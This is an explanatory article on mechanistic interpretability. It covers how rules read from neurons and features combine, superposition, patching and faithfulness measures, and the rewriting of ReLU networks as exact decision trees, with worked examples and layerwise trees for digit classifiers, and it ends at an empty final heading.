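# How simple rules in the layers of a neural network combine into its behaviour

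## Rules, layers and the ways rules can combine

An artificial neural network is a program that turns one set of numbers into another through a series of layers. The input might be the pixels of a photograph or the words of a sentence in numerical form, and the output is a score for each possible answer. A long automatic process called training, rather than a programmer, determines the steps in between by adjusting millions or billions of numbers. Training doesn't produce a description of what those numbers do, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work one out from the finished network. Much of their work consists of finding small rules of the form "if this pattern is present, raise that score". Finding such rules is easier than determining whether together they explain the whole network.

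### The parts of a network

The smallest part of a neural network is the unit, or neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and a fixed number called the bias, and usually passes the sum through a nonlinear function. A simple example is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For example, a unit might compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(2a - b - 1)$, where $a$ is 1 if a photograph contains a wheel and 0 otherwise, and $b$ is 1 if it contains a wing and 0 otherwise. A wheel without a wing gives 1. A wheel with a wing gives 0, and so does any photograph without a wheel. The two weights and the bias therefore define a rule that turns the unit on exactly when there is a wheel and no wing.

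A layer is a set of units that process the same inputs in parallel and pass their outputs to the next layer. In an image network, an early layer might have units that detect edges at various angles, and the next layer might have units that detect corners. The activation pattern is the list of which ReLU units are on and which are off for a given input. When this pattern is fixed, the network's computation consists only of multiplication and addition, which is why a ReLU network is exactly equivalent to a decision tree.

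Language models mostly use a design called the transformer. It treats text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one running vector for each position in the row, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this stream as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and every layer reads from it and adds its own result back. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the vector after layer $\ell$ is

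$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (\text{attention}_k + \text{MLP}_k),$$

where $h_0$ encodes the token itself. Even $h_0$ alone can do useful work. At the token "Barack" it can raise the score of "Obama" with no help from any layer.

The two terms in the sum represent the two kinds of work a transformer layer does. An attention head copies a weighted average of information from earlier positions to the current one. In "The keys to the cabinet", a head might copy the fact that "keys" is plural to the end of the phrase, where a verb comes next. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer transforms each position separately using many units, one of which might respond to a plural subject by making "are" more likely. At the end, the model converts the vector at the last position into logits, one score for every token that could follow, and turns these into probabilities.

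### What a rule claims

A rule is a statement that a unit, feature or layer responds in a stated way when its input meets a stated condition. The condition can have several parts. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) introduced an automatic way to describe a single neuron with a formula that joins labels using AND, OR and NOT. An earlier method had given each unit of an image network the one label that fitted it best. Mu and Andreas applied their method to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 network that recognises scenes. For each unit, a program searched for the formula whose matching regions in annotated photographs best overlapped the regions where the unit responded strongly. The formula for one unit was "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". Another unit, which the older method had labelled "bullring", responded to many kinds of sports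 grounds, but not to football fields.

Formulas of up to ten terms raised the average overlap from 0.059 to 0.099, a 68% improvement. Formula and unit still coincide in only about a tenth of the area that either one covers, and the comparison includes only the strongest 0.5% of responses. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, built an algorithm that provably finds the best formula under the same restrictions. They found that, where concepts overlap, 10–40% of the formulas from the earlier search were not the best possible.

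The formulas had some practical use. A unit that responds to water that is not blue contributes to the answer "swimming hole". When Mu and Andreas made the water in a photograph blue, the answer changed to "grotto", both in the network they had studied and in others. But they warned that such explanations cannot "establish definitive causal chains between inputs and decisions".

Their warning is easier to follow if we separate three claims that a person may be making by writing a rule beside a unit. The weakest is that the rule predicts when the unit is active. A stronger claim is that the unit affects the output in the way the rule describes, so that changing the unit changes the output. The strongest is that the rules together reproduce what the network does. A researcher can establish the first claim and still be wrong about the other two.

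It is easy to mismeasure how well a label predicts a unit's activity. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, imagine a unit that responds to pets and test it on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The label "animal" has perfect recall, because every picture that activates the unit shows an animal, but it is too broad, because half of the animals don't activate the unit. The label "dog" is too narrow. Every dog activates the unit, so the label has perfect precision, but it misses the cat. In perhaps the most common test in the field, people look at the inputs that activate a unit most and judge whether the label fits. This test measures only recall, so it cannot detect a label that is too broad. Of the 18 measures that Oikarinen and colleagues examined, five passed both of their basic checks.

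Real labels are less accurate than the pets example might suggest. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested descriptions that the language model GPT-4 had written for neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. They drew 300 from the descriptions that GPT-4's own scoring rated best. The average precision was 0.64 and the average recall was 0.50. One neuron, described as responding to colour words, did not respond to "magenta". The original scores were high because they came from ten text samples per neuron, five with the neuron's strongest responses and five chosen at random, and a random sample rarely contains a case where the description fails.

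### Chaining, adding, gating and correcting

Composition is how rules combine to produce the network's output. One rule's output can become a condition of a later rule, or it can be added to the outputs of other rules. An invented spam filter can show the main kinds of composition. It gives each message a score and rejects any that score above 1.

In chaining, one rule's output is another rule's condition. Let unit $A$ equal 1 when a message contains a currency sign and unit $B$ equal 1 when it contains a long number. A unit in the next layer takes only $A$ and $B$ as input, not the text itself. It computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(A + B - 1)$ and so responds to sums of money. *Zoom In* (2020), an essay on image networks, reports such chains in a real network, where a car is detected from wheels and windows, and a dog's head from eyes, snout, fur and tongue. Transformers chain attention heads too.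 Suppose a model has to continue the token sequence A B C A B. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, a head in an early layer copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position of C holds information about the first B. A later head, working at the second B, uses that information to put most of its attention weight on the position of C, and copies C from there.

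Rules whose results are added together need no such dependence. Suppose the filter has twenty units for words such as "free", "winner" and "urgent", each worth 0.3. One of these words isn't enough for the filter to reject a message, but four are. Transformers combine rules this way naturally, because every part adds its result to the same vector, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and their colleagues showed that a transformer with one layer of attention heads and no MLP layers is exactly a sum of separate paths, one running directly from the current token to the output and one through each head. Each head's path contains a large table of weak rules of the form "A appeared earlier and B is here now, so adjust the score of C".

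In gating, one rule controls whether another has any effect. Let $m$ be the filter's evidence about money, between 0 and 10, and let $g$ be 1 when the sender is in the user's address book and 0 otherwise. The unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(m - 10g)$ outputs $m$ for unknown senders and 0 for known ones. Anyone who studied the unit only on messages from known senders would conclude that it does nothing. Attention heads gate differently. Their attention weights determine which earlier positions contribute, and a separate calculation determines what information those positions contribute.

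In correcting, a later rule undoes an earlier error. The filter adds 2 points for "prize", then a unit in a later layer subtracts 2 if "Nobel" comes just before the word. The final score is the same as if a gate had blocked the first rule, but the first unit still fires, so removing the later one brings the mistake back. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of correcting in real transformers, in units whose output weights are close to the negative of their input weights. Such a unit reads something from the residual stream and writes roughly its opposite.

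These are human descriptions, and the underlying arithmetic does not separate them. A correction is the addition of a negative number, and the ReLU gate above is a sum with a threshold. The distinctions still matter because they change what a tester should expect. Removing one of twenty weak rules hardly changes the score, while removing one rule from a chain can destroy the result.

### Units that respond to unrelated patterns

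Unlike the examples so far, many real units don't have one simple condition. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. Researchers call such units polysemantic. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 of their units by hand and classed 31% as polysemantic, including one whose best short formula was "operating room OR castle OR bathroom". One can write a rule for such a unit, but the rule gives little idea of how later layers use its output.

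The leading explanation is superposition, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained very small networks to compress five features into a two-dimensional layer and then recover them. A feature is a direction in a layer's activity that stands for one property of the input. When all the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, in two opposed pairs. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

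Rarity helps because features interfere mainly when they occur together. Suppose the five directions have equal length and one feature is present at strength 1. The reading along each neighbouring direction, 72° away, is $\cos 72° \approx 0.31$, although that feature is absent. The readings along the two directions 144° away are about −0.81, which a ReLU sets to zero, and a slightly negative bias removes the 0.31 as well. But if the two features on either side of an absent third are both present, they produce a false reading of 0.62 for it. When features are rare, this seldom happens, and the network gains more from the extra storage than it loses in errors. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so the saving could be very large when there are many dimensions.

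Whether large language models do this for the same reason is less certain. Barez and colleagues call superposition in these models a hypothesis, and they cite work by Lecomte and others showing that polysemantic units can arise even when a network has enough neurons for every feature.

Either way, researchers often stop writing rules for units and write them for features. To find the features they train a replacement network, a sparse and more readable network that imitates part of the model. A sparse autoencoder takes a layer's activity $h$, computes from it a much longer list of numbers $z$, most of them zero, and rebuilds an approximation $\hat h$ from that list. Training minimises

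$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1,$$

where the first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises large or numerous entries in $z$. With luck each entry then tracks one property. A transcoder has the same form but takes the input of an MLP layer and imitates its output, so it stands in for a step of the computation, where an autoencoder only redescribes the activity at one place. Rules read from either are, strictly, rules about the imitation, and how closely it follows the original is a matter of dispute.

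### Ablation, patching and faithfulness

Researchers have to interfere with a part to show that it affects the output. In ablation, they remove the part, or fix its activity at zero or at its average value, and record what changes. This doesn't show why the part matters, and it may matter for many reasons at once. Activation patching is more selective. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain it in *How to use and interpret activation patching* with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves the activity of one part, then runs the Colosseum prompt with that part's activity replaced by the saved activity. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the part carries information about which landmark the prompt names. The test doesn't show which parts handle English grammar, because both prompts use the same grammar.

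How the rules combine affects what patching can find. Suppose an output needs both $A$ and $B$. Disrupting either one in a good run breaks the behaviour, so both show up, but restoring only one in a bad run has no effect. If either $A$ or $B$ is enough, restoring one in a bad run recovers the behaviour, but disrupting only one in a good run appears harmless. Real models contain this kind of redundancy. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which become active when an experimenter disables the head that normally performs a task. In one study, they made up for about 70% of the lost effect. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) also reports that different ways of corrupting the prompt and measuring the change can lead to different interpretations.

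Huang and colleagues applied a swap of this kind to their GPT-2 XL neurons. If a neuron carries the year in "The year after 2023 is", giving it the value it takes for another year should change the model's answer to match. They could not find evidence that the neurons had the effects their labels implied. The test is strict because a neuron that makes one small contribution among many would fail it. Still, the result shows that a label can partly predict a neuron's activity and be far from a causal account of what the neuron does.

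Faithfulness measures how closely an explanation, run in place of the network or of part of it, reproduces what the network does. The explanation is often a circuit, a small subset of parts and connections said to carry out one behaviour. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, fix everything outside the circuit at its average value and compute

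$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{whole model}) - m(\text{nothing})},$$

averaging top and bottom over many inputs. Here $m$ is a measure such as the logit of the right answer minus that of a wrong one, and "nothing" means that every part is at its average. If the whole model scores 4, the circuit 3 and the empty model 0, faithfulness is 0.75. A companion measure, completeness, ablates the circuit and keeps the rest; a perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness, because nothing useful remains without it. In practice, Barez and colleagues write, a circuit typically accounts for 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour.

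Arora's team used these measures to challenge the routine use of replacement networks. Earlier comparisons had used an MLP layer's output, after the layer had mixed its units together. When the team instead measured the units just after the nonlinear function, where each still has its own number, the circuits shrank about a hundredfold. With a better method of choosing which units to keep, a circuit of around 200 neurons in the language model Llama 3.1 8B gave nearly perfect scores on subject-verb agreement, and it was about as compact as circuits of autoencoder features.

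## A small ReLU network rewritten exactly as a decision tree

Anyone who has the weights of a network built only from ReLU layers can rewrite it as a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in a formula. The tree gives the same output as the network for every input, whereas a circuit that accounts for most of a behaviour leaves the rest unexplained. Small networks of this kind show exactly how the rules in one layer affect the rules in the next. We can also use them to ask how much an exact account helps a reader.

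### Why a fixed pattern leaves one linear formula

ReLU multiplies a unit's value by 1 when the unit is on and by 0 when it is off. If we know the activation pattern for an input, we can replace the ReLUs with those ones and zeros. The network then computes a weighted sum of weighted sums, which is itself a weighted sum.

Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020), in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, write this out for a network with $L$ hidden layers. Let $W_0, \dots, W_L$ be the weight matrices and $b_0, \dots, b_L$ the biases. Let $D_\ell$ be a matrix with zeros everywhere except on its diagonal, which has a 1 for each unit of hidden layer $\ell$ that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. Then every input $x$ with that activation pattern has the output

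$$f(x) = W_L D_L W_{L-1} D_{L-1} \cdots W_1 D_1 W_0\, x + \tilde b,$$

$$\tilde b = b_L + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} W_L D_L \cdots W_\ell D_\ell\, b_{\ell-1}.$$

The product runs from right to left. $W_0$ weighs the inputs, $D_1$ deletes the units that are off, $W_1$ combines the ones that are left, and so on to the output. The weights are the same for every input, and only the on/off matrices differ. (A classifier usually turns the result into probabilities afterwards, which doesn't affect the argument.)

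All the inputs that share a pattern form an activation region. Inside a region the network is one linear formula, and at its border some unit switches on or off. Each border lies where a weighted sum of the inputs equals zero, so regions have flat sides, and a straight line between two points in a region stays inside it.

We build the tree by working out the pattern one unit at a time. The first-layer units test weighted sums of the input. The results determine $D_1$, and once $D_1$ is known, the second-layer units also test weighted sums of the input. Each result selects a branch, each complete path corresponds to one pattern, and the leaf at the end holds that pattern's formula. Villani and McBurney (2023) prove in *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* that every feedforward ReLU network has an exactly equivalent tree of this kind.

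### Two layers worked through

Consider a layer with one input between 0 and 1 that computes

$$g(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5).$$

The layer's first unit is on for every input above 0, and its second switches on at 0.5. The layer therefore computes $2x$ below 0.5 and $2x - 4(x - 0.5) = 2 - 2x$ from 0.5 upwards. Its output rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, so a second copy of the layer can take it as input. The network in this example applies the layer twice, $f(x) = g(g(x))$.

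The second copy, like the first, changes its formula when its input reaches 0.5, but its input is $g(x)$ instead of $x$. When $x$ is below 0.5, the second layer receives $2x$, which is at least 0.5 if $x$ is at least 0.25. When $x$ is 0.5 or more, it receives $2 - 2x$, which is at least 0.5 if $x$ is at most 0.75. The single test in the second layer therefore becomes two different tests on $x$, and the tree has four leaves.

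| First layer's test | Second layer's test, in terms of $x$ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| $x < 0.5$ | $x < 0.25$ | $2(2x) = 4x$ |
| $x < 0.5$ | $x \ge 0.25$ | $2 - 2(2x) = 2 - 4x$ |
| $x \ge 0.5$ | $x \le 0.75$ | $2 - 2(2 - 2x) = 4x - 2$ |
| $x \ge 0.5$ | $x > 0.75$ | $2(2 - 2x) = 4 - 4x$ |

When $x = 0.3$, the second unit in the first layer is off, so the layer outputs $2 \times 0.3 = 0.6$. In the second layer both units are on, and the output is $2 \times 0.6 - 4 \times 0.1 = 0.8$. In the tree, 0.3 is below 0.5 and at least 0.25, which leads to the leaf $2 - 4x$. This gives the same output, $2 - 4 \times 0.3 = 0.8$.

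The matrix formula gives the same leaf. For this input $D_1$ keeps only the first unit and $D_2$ keeps both, so the coefficient of $x$ is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -4 \end{pmatrix}
\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}
\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -4 \\ 2 & -4 \end{pmatrix}
\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}
\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = -4.$$

The constant 2 is the second layer's bias of −0.5 multiplied by −4. At $x = 0.6$, the only difference is that the last 0 in $D_1$ becomes a 1, and the same weights then give a coefficient of +4.

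The second-layer unit applies a fixed rule to its inputs from the first layer, but its rule about $x$ depends on which first-layer units are on. Someone who studied the unit only on inputs below 0.5 would write "on when $x$ is at least 0.25", and would be wrong about $x = 0.9$. With two layers, the two cases can still be combined into one rule, "on when $x$ is between 0.25 and 0.75". The corresponding unit in a third layer is on in two separate intervals, from 0.125 to 0.375 and from 0.625 to 0.875, and the one in a tenth layer is on in 256 intervals.

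With more than one input, the later unit's border also changes direction. Sudjianto and colleagues built an example with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between −1 and 1. Its first layer has two units,

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\tfrac{x_2 - x_1}{\sqrt 2}\right), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\tfrac{x_1 + x_2}{\sqrt 2}\right),$$

which switch on and off at the diagonals of the square and so cut it into four quarters. One of the four units in the second layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2/4 - 0.3)$. In the top quarter both $h_1$ and $h_2$ are positive, and the unit's border is the slanted line $h_1 + h_2/4 = 0.3$. In the left quarter $h_2$ is zero, so the unit switches on when $h_1$ passes 0.3 and ignores $h_2$ entirely. In the right quarter it ignores $h_1$ and needs $h_2$ to pass 1.2. In the bottom quarter it is never on.

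Together, the four second-layer units divide the top quarter into 11 regions, the left and right quarters into 5 each, and leave the bottom quarter whole. That makes 22 regions, although six units have $2^6 = 64$ conceivable patterns. The other 42 would require contradictory conditions.

### How the number of pieces grows with depth

In the stacked example, every straight piece of the output runs all the way between 0 and 1, so it crosses 0.5 once and another copy of $g$ bends it into two pieces. With $k$ layers, $2k$ units produce $2^k$ pieces. Twenty layers therefore produce more than a million pieces from 40 units. A network with one input and a single hidden layer of 40 units produces at most 41 pieces, because each unit adds at most one bend.

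Lee and Jaakkola (2019), in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, use this growth in the opposite direction, training networks to obtain trees. The derivative of a ReLU network is constant within each region, so it can serve as a tree with one fixed value at each leaf. They show that $M$ units are enough to represent a tree with $2^M$ leaves, because the leaves share their parameters. In the stacked example, a million formulas likewise come from a handful of reused weights. A tree that lists those formulas separately is exact, but it is a far longer description than the network.

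### Trees from trained networks

Trained networks are less regular than the stacked example, and their trees can reveal faults. Aytekin (2022), in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, trained a network with two hidden layers of two units each to compute $y = x^2$, using 5,000 examples with $x$ between −2.5 and 2.5. The units used leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by 0.3 instead of 0, so the matrices $D_\ell$ contain ones and 0.3s. Four units give a tree with 16 leaves, but no input can reach most of them. For instance, one branch checks whether $x$ is below 0.32 even though only values below −1.16 get that far. After Aytekin removed such tests, five leaves remained.

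These five formulas describe the whole network. Between −1.16 and 0.11 it computes $-1.00x - 0.12$, which gives −0.22 at $x = 0.1$, although no square is negative. Above 1 it computes $3.47x - 2.83$, which gives about 32 at $x = 10$, where the right answer is 100. Aytekin also notes that the borders aren't symmetric around zero, so the network doesn't reproduce the symmetry of $x^2$, which is the same for $x$ and $-x$. A graph of the output between −2.5 and 2.5 would show some of this, but only the formulas give the output at every value outside that range.

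Aytekin extends the equivalence to convolutional and recurrent networks and to any activation function, but for smooth functions the extension is only formal. A smooth curve is like a line with infinitely many bends, so even one unit would need infinitely many branches. Villani and McBurney show that if a network multiplies the outputs of two layers, a fixed pattern gives a higher-order formula instead of a linear one. Attention heads multiply the information they copy by weights that depend on the text, so the trees in this section don't carry over to transformers.

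*Towards Interpretable ANNs* (Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass, 2020) introduced EC-DT, the first practical converter of those compared here. The program, designed for fully connected ReLU classifiers, goes through the units layer by layer, writes a rule for each possible pattern and discards rules with contradictory conditions. Nguyen and colleagues tested it on 20 problems, using networks with two hidden layers of five units each. The rules matched the networks' outputs on every test input, while ordinary decision trees fitted to those outputs matched between 85% and nearly 100% of them, depending on the problem. The exact rule sets were still fairly small, averaging about 10 rules for a thyroid dataset and 46 for a banknote dataset. But Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the tree grows exponentially with the network. Aytekin makes the same point with a first layer of 64 units, which alone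 produces $2^{64}$ branches before any pruning.

*Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) presents RENTT, a program that avoids building the full tree. RENTT runs a data set through the network, records which activation patterns occur and creates branches only for those. It then multiplies the matrices to get the tests and the final formulas. The paper's mathematics covers fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks whose activation functions are made of straight pieces, and it includes the biases and offsets that Aytekin mostly left out. So far the code handles only fully connected networks, but unlike EC-DT it can convert networks that predict a number as well as those that choose a class.

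Networks with hidden layers of 8 and 4 units became trees of 39 to 398 nodes. A larger network, with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, predicts the type of forest on a plot of land from 54 measurements. Its tree has 7,638,684 nodes, about 13 for each of the 581,012 plots in the data. In every case the tree was as accurate as the network.

Monke and colleagues compared RENTT with EC-DT on three small classification data sets. RENTT's running time grew roughly as the number of hidden units to the power of 1.3 to 1.5, and its memory use grew as that number to the power of 1.7 to 1.9. For EC-DT, the fitted powers were about 19 for time and 8.7 for memory. If these trends held up to 10,000 hidden units, RENTT would take 3 to 30 minutes and EC-DT around $10^{49}$ years. RENTT would also need 31 to 630 gigabytes of memory, and the test workstation had 96.

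Much of this gain comes from solving a smaller problem. RENTT's tree contains only the patterns found in a data set, so it can't have more leaves than the data set has records. The largest of the three sets has 1,728 records, one for each car. As units are added to the network, RENTT's tree soon stops gaining many leaves, while the number of conceivable patterns that EC-DT has to consider doubles with each unit. But RENTT's tree is guaranteed to match the network only on the data used to build it, because a new input may have a pattern for which the tree has no path. RENTT could add the missing path, as Monke and colleagues point out, but only if the user keeps the original network.

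Images make the problem worse because a convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position, and the tree has to treat each position as a separate unit. Eight 3-by-3 filters on a 28-by-28-pixel image make $26 \times 26 \times 8 = 5{,}408$ units, each of which is a level of the tree. Many image networks then keep only the largest value in each small window. Finding it by comparing every pair takes six more tests for a window of four values. Monke and colleagues concede that scaling problems may still arise on image tasks, and their experiments use only simple functions or tables of measurements.

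### Leaf formulas compared with LIME and SHAP

The formulas at the leaves can serve as a check on two popular methods for scoring how much each input variable matters to a decision. LIME fits a simple model to the network's answers on inputs close to the one being explained. SHAP takes the difference between the network's output and its average output, and divides that difference among the variables. Neither method uses the weights. RENTT takes two scores for each variable from the leaf's formula. The variable's effect is its coefficient, and its contribution is the coefficient times the variable's value. In the leaf $2 - 4x$ from the stacked example, at $x = 0.3$, the effect of $x$ is −4 and its contribution is −1.2.

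Monke and colleagues first tested functions with known answers. For a network that computes $|x|$, the leaves gave the correct effects of −1 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones. SHAP's scores had the same slopes but were 0.5 lower throughout. LIME's scores formed flat steps, whose shape depended on its settings. On real data the methods disagreed much more. The relative difference between RENTT's scores and those of LIME, SHAP and a third method ranged from about 150% to 550% for networks that predict a number, and from about 1,700% to 10,400% for classifiers. The three other methods were generally closer to one another than to RENTT.

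Monke and colleagues' conclusion from these results, that existing methods fail to reproduce known ground truth, is too strong. For $|x|$ at $x = 0.6$, RENTT credits the variable with 0.6 because it measures from zero, while SHAP credits it with 0.1 because it measures from an average output of 0.5. Both values are correct for their baselines. Monke and colleagues acknowledge that these baselines, and different meanings of "importance", affect the comparison, but their error figures still include the difference in baselines. For classifiers, a leaf formula also gives the score before it is converted into a probability, so its coefficients can be far larger than those of a method that explains the probability itself.

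### Whether the tree explains the network

Decision trees are known for being easy to read because most of them test one variable at a time, such as whether a person's income is below a certain amount. A tree made from a network tests weighted sums instead. In another of Aytekin's examples, a network separates two crescent-shaped groups of points, and the first test in its tree is whether $-0.98x - 0.49y + 0.95$ is greater than 0. With two inputs, a reader can still draw the boundary as a line on paper. In the forest network, every test has 54 weights and a constant. A complete path has 96 tests, one for each hidden unit, and so contains 5,280 numbers before anyone removes the redundant tests. Explaining a single prediction by its path therefore takes almost as many numbers as the entire network, which has 5,831 weights and biases. Monke and colleagues call the trees "too complex to understand",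 so they reduce them to scores for each variable.

The tree can also be much more complicated than the function the network computes. One of their networks learned the linear formula $4a + b + 0.001c$ almost perfectly, but its tree has 48 nodes. The tree is this large because the hidden units still switch on and off from one input to another, and it records every switch, including those that hardly change the result.

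A single leaf formula is more useful than the whole tree because it gives the exact change in the output for a small change in any variable. Finding it doesn't require the tree, only running the network on the input, noting which units are on and multiplying the matrices. But the formula holds only within its region, and a region can be so small that it contains a single record. The formula then describes the network correctly at that point but is too narrow to be much of a rule. Sudjianto and colleagues trained a network with four hidden layers of 40 units on credit data with 35 variables. The roughly 7,900 training records fell into 7,423 regions, 98.2% of which contained only one record or only one outcome.

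The formula for a larger region can also be a poor guide to the rest of the data. In a simpler test, Sudjianto and colleagues used a network to separate two rings of points, one inside the other. Within the second-largest region, which held 60 points, that region's formula ranked a point of one class above a point of the other 92% of the time. Over the whole data set it did so about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. They regard very small regions as a sign of overfitting and suggest merging them with their neighbours. The merged model is easier to read and sometimes predicts better, but it no longer computes the same function as the original network.

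How closely a shorter set of rules can match the network depends on the problem. Nguyen and colleagues tested a second method, which fits an ordinary decision tree to the activity of the last hidden layer and then translates the tree's tests back into the input variables. On the banknote data, it agreed with the network on 99.8% of test inputs using about 4 rules, while the exact conversion needed 46. On a set of particle-physics data, it agreed only 87% of the time. In *Exploring layerwise decision making in DNNs*, Mouton and Davel (2021) look for short trees by fitting them to each layer's on/off codes instead.

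## An image classifier described layer by layer with decision trees

An exact tree for a whole image classifier would be far too large to read. Each of Mouton and Davel's trees uses only the on/off code of a single layer (its part of the activation pattern, written as ones and zeros) to predict the class of the image. For the later layers of a network that recognises handwritten digits, nine tests are enough. A set of such trees shows at what depth the digits become easy to tell apart, but not how one layer's code produces the next. Researchers who try to add those links tend to get too many rules or inaccurate ones.

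### Units as yes/no classifiers

The idea behind the trees comes from *DNNs as Layers of Cooperating Classifiers*, in which Davel, Theunissen and colleagues (2020) treated each ReLU unit as a small classifier that is on for some images and off for the rest. They trained fully connected networks on two standard sets of small greyscale images, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing, each with ten classes. In a digit network with ten hidden layers of 100 units, most units in the first two layers were on for some images of several digits. Deeper in the network, a unit was on for either almost all images of a digit or none of them.

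To measure this change, Davel and colleagues looked at how many different codes a layer produces for images of one class. If $p_k$ is the share of the class's images that have code $k$, the perplexity is

$$P = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big),$$

which is roughly the number of codes in regular use. It is 1 if all the images share a code, 2 if they are split evenly between two codes, and 1,000 if each of 1,000 images has its own. In networks that were wide and deep enough, perplexity was close to 1,000 in the first two layers, about the number of test images per class. It then dropped sharply, and in the later layers it was very near 1.

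They also tested how well the codes alone identify the class. From the training images, they estimated how often each unit is on for each class. For a new image, they multiplied the probabilities of the observed on/off states of all the units in a layer, as if the units were independent, and chose the most probable class. A second classifier used the size of each unit's input sum instead of its on/off state. In the later layers of a six-layer clothing network, the two classifiers were almost equally accurate and did about as well as the network itself. Davel and colleagues conclude that once a network reaches this stage, further layers mostly pass the class information forward.

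*On-Off Pattern Encoding and Path-Count Encoding as Deep Neural Network Representations* (2024) describes a more direct test of whether a trained network can work from the code alone. The test replaces a layer's activity with its ones and zeros and lets the remaining layers run. Accuracy fell when the replacement was in an intermediate layer and was much higher when it was in the last ReLU layer. The later layers weren't retrained on the new values, so the code may contain more information than the test shows. Still, the result suggests that how strongly a unit is on matters in the middle of a network.

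### Ten trees for one network

Mouton and Davel built their trees from the same kind of code. They trained networks on images of digits until the networks classified all 55,000 training images correctly, then ran the images through and recorded the code at every layer. They kept one copy of each distinct code and labelled it with the digit it came from, or with the most common digit if there were several. They then used a standard program called CART to fit a tree to each layer's labelled codes. Each test in a tree checks whether a particular unit is on. To classify a new image with a layer's tree, they ran the image through the network up to that layer and gave the tree the resulting code.

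The figures below are for networks with ten hidden layers of 100 units, averaged over three training runs.

| Layer | Distinct codes | Tests in the tree | Tree's accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54,739 | 4,682 | 89.60% |
| 2 | 52,265 | 1,341 | 95.67% |
| 3 | 26,357 | 184 | 97.47% |
| 4 | 5,236 | 33 | 97.77% |
| 5 | 900 | 14 | 97.85% |
| 7 | 161 | 9 | 97.85% |
| 10 | 196 | 9 | 97.81% |

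In the first layer nearly every image has its own code. The tree classifies all the training images correctly, but it needs 4,682 tests on 100 units and does much worse on new images, which is closer to memorising than to finding a rule. By layer 5, a tree with 14 tests comes close to the network's accuracy of about 98%. From layer 7 onwards the trees need only nine tests, the fewest possible, because each test adds one leaf and ten digits need ten leaves.

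A tree this small is easy to read. In the tree for one network's last hidden layer, the first test is whether unit 66 is on, which happens only for zeros. Other units are on for several digits, and the tree combines them to narrow down the digit. Mouton and Davel illustrate each branch with the average of the training images that reach it.

Many of the codes are rare, and Mouton and Davel tried leaving those out. When they kept only codes shared by at least 100 training images, the first two layers had none left. Layer 5 kept 62 of its 900, which gave a tree of nine tests with 96.41% accuracy on new images. At layer 10 they could raise the threshold to 1,000 images, keep 15 codes and still reach 95.75%. Removing the other 181 codes lowered accuracy by only about two percentage points. At layer 4, the 1,000-image threshold left an average of seven tests. A tree with seven tests has eight leaves,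 too few to cover all ten digits, and accuracy fell to 75.58%.

Some images share a code with images of another class. In the fifth layer of a digit network with 20 units per layer, four oddly drawn 5s had the same code as 3,221 ordinary 3s. In a clothing network with 40 units per layer, one unusual shirt shared its code with 2,189 pairs of trousers. The tree has to give all images with the same code the same label, so it labels the four 5s as 3s. The network classifies them correctly, as it does every training image, so it must also use how strongly the units are on, which the code leaves out. Mouton and Davel found no codes shared between classes at any depth in the digit networks with 100 units per layer.

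They describe the trees as approximations and argue, from the similar accuracies, that the trees closely mimic the network. Similar accuracy is a fairly loose test of this, because if the tree and the network are each wrong on about 2% of images, they could still disagree on up to 4%. CART also selects units because they separate the classes, whether or not later layers depend on them. When many units in a layer carry the same information about the class, the nine in the tree may be only one of many possible sets.

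A bigger limitation is that each tree takes the network's own activity as its input. The tree for layer 5 has 14 tests, but using it requires first running five layers of the network, which have about 118,000 weights. The tree shows that the digits are easy to separate by layer 5, but it does not explain how the first five layers separated them.

### Rules from one layer to the next

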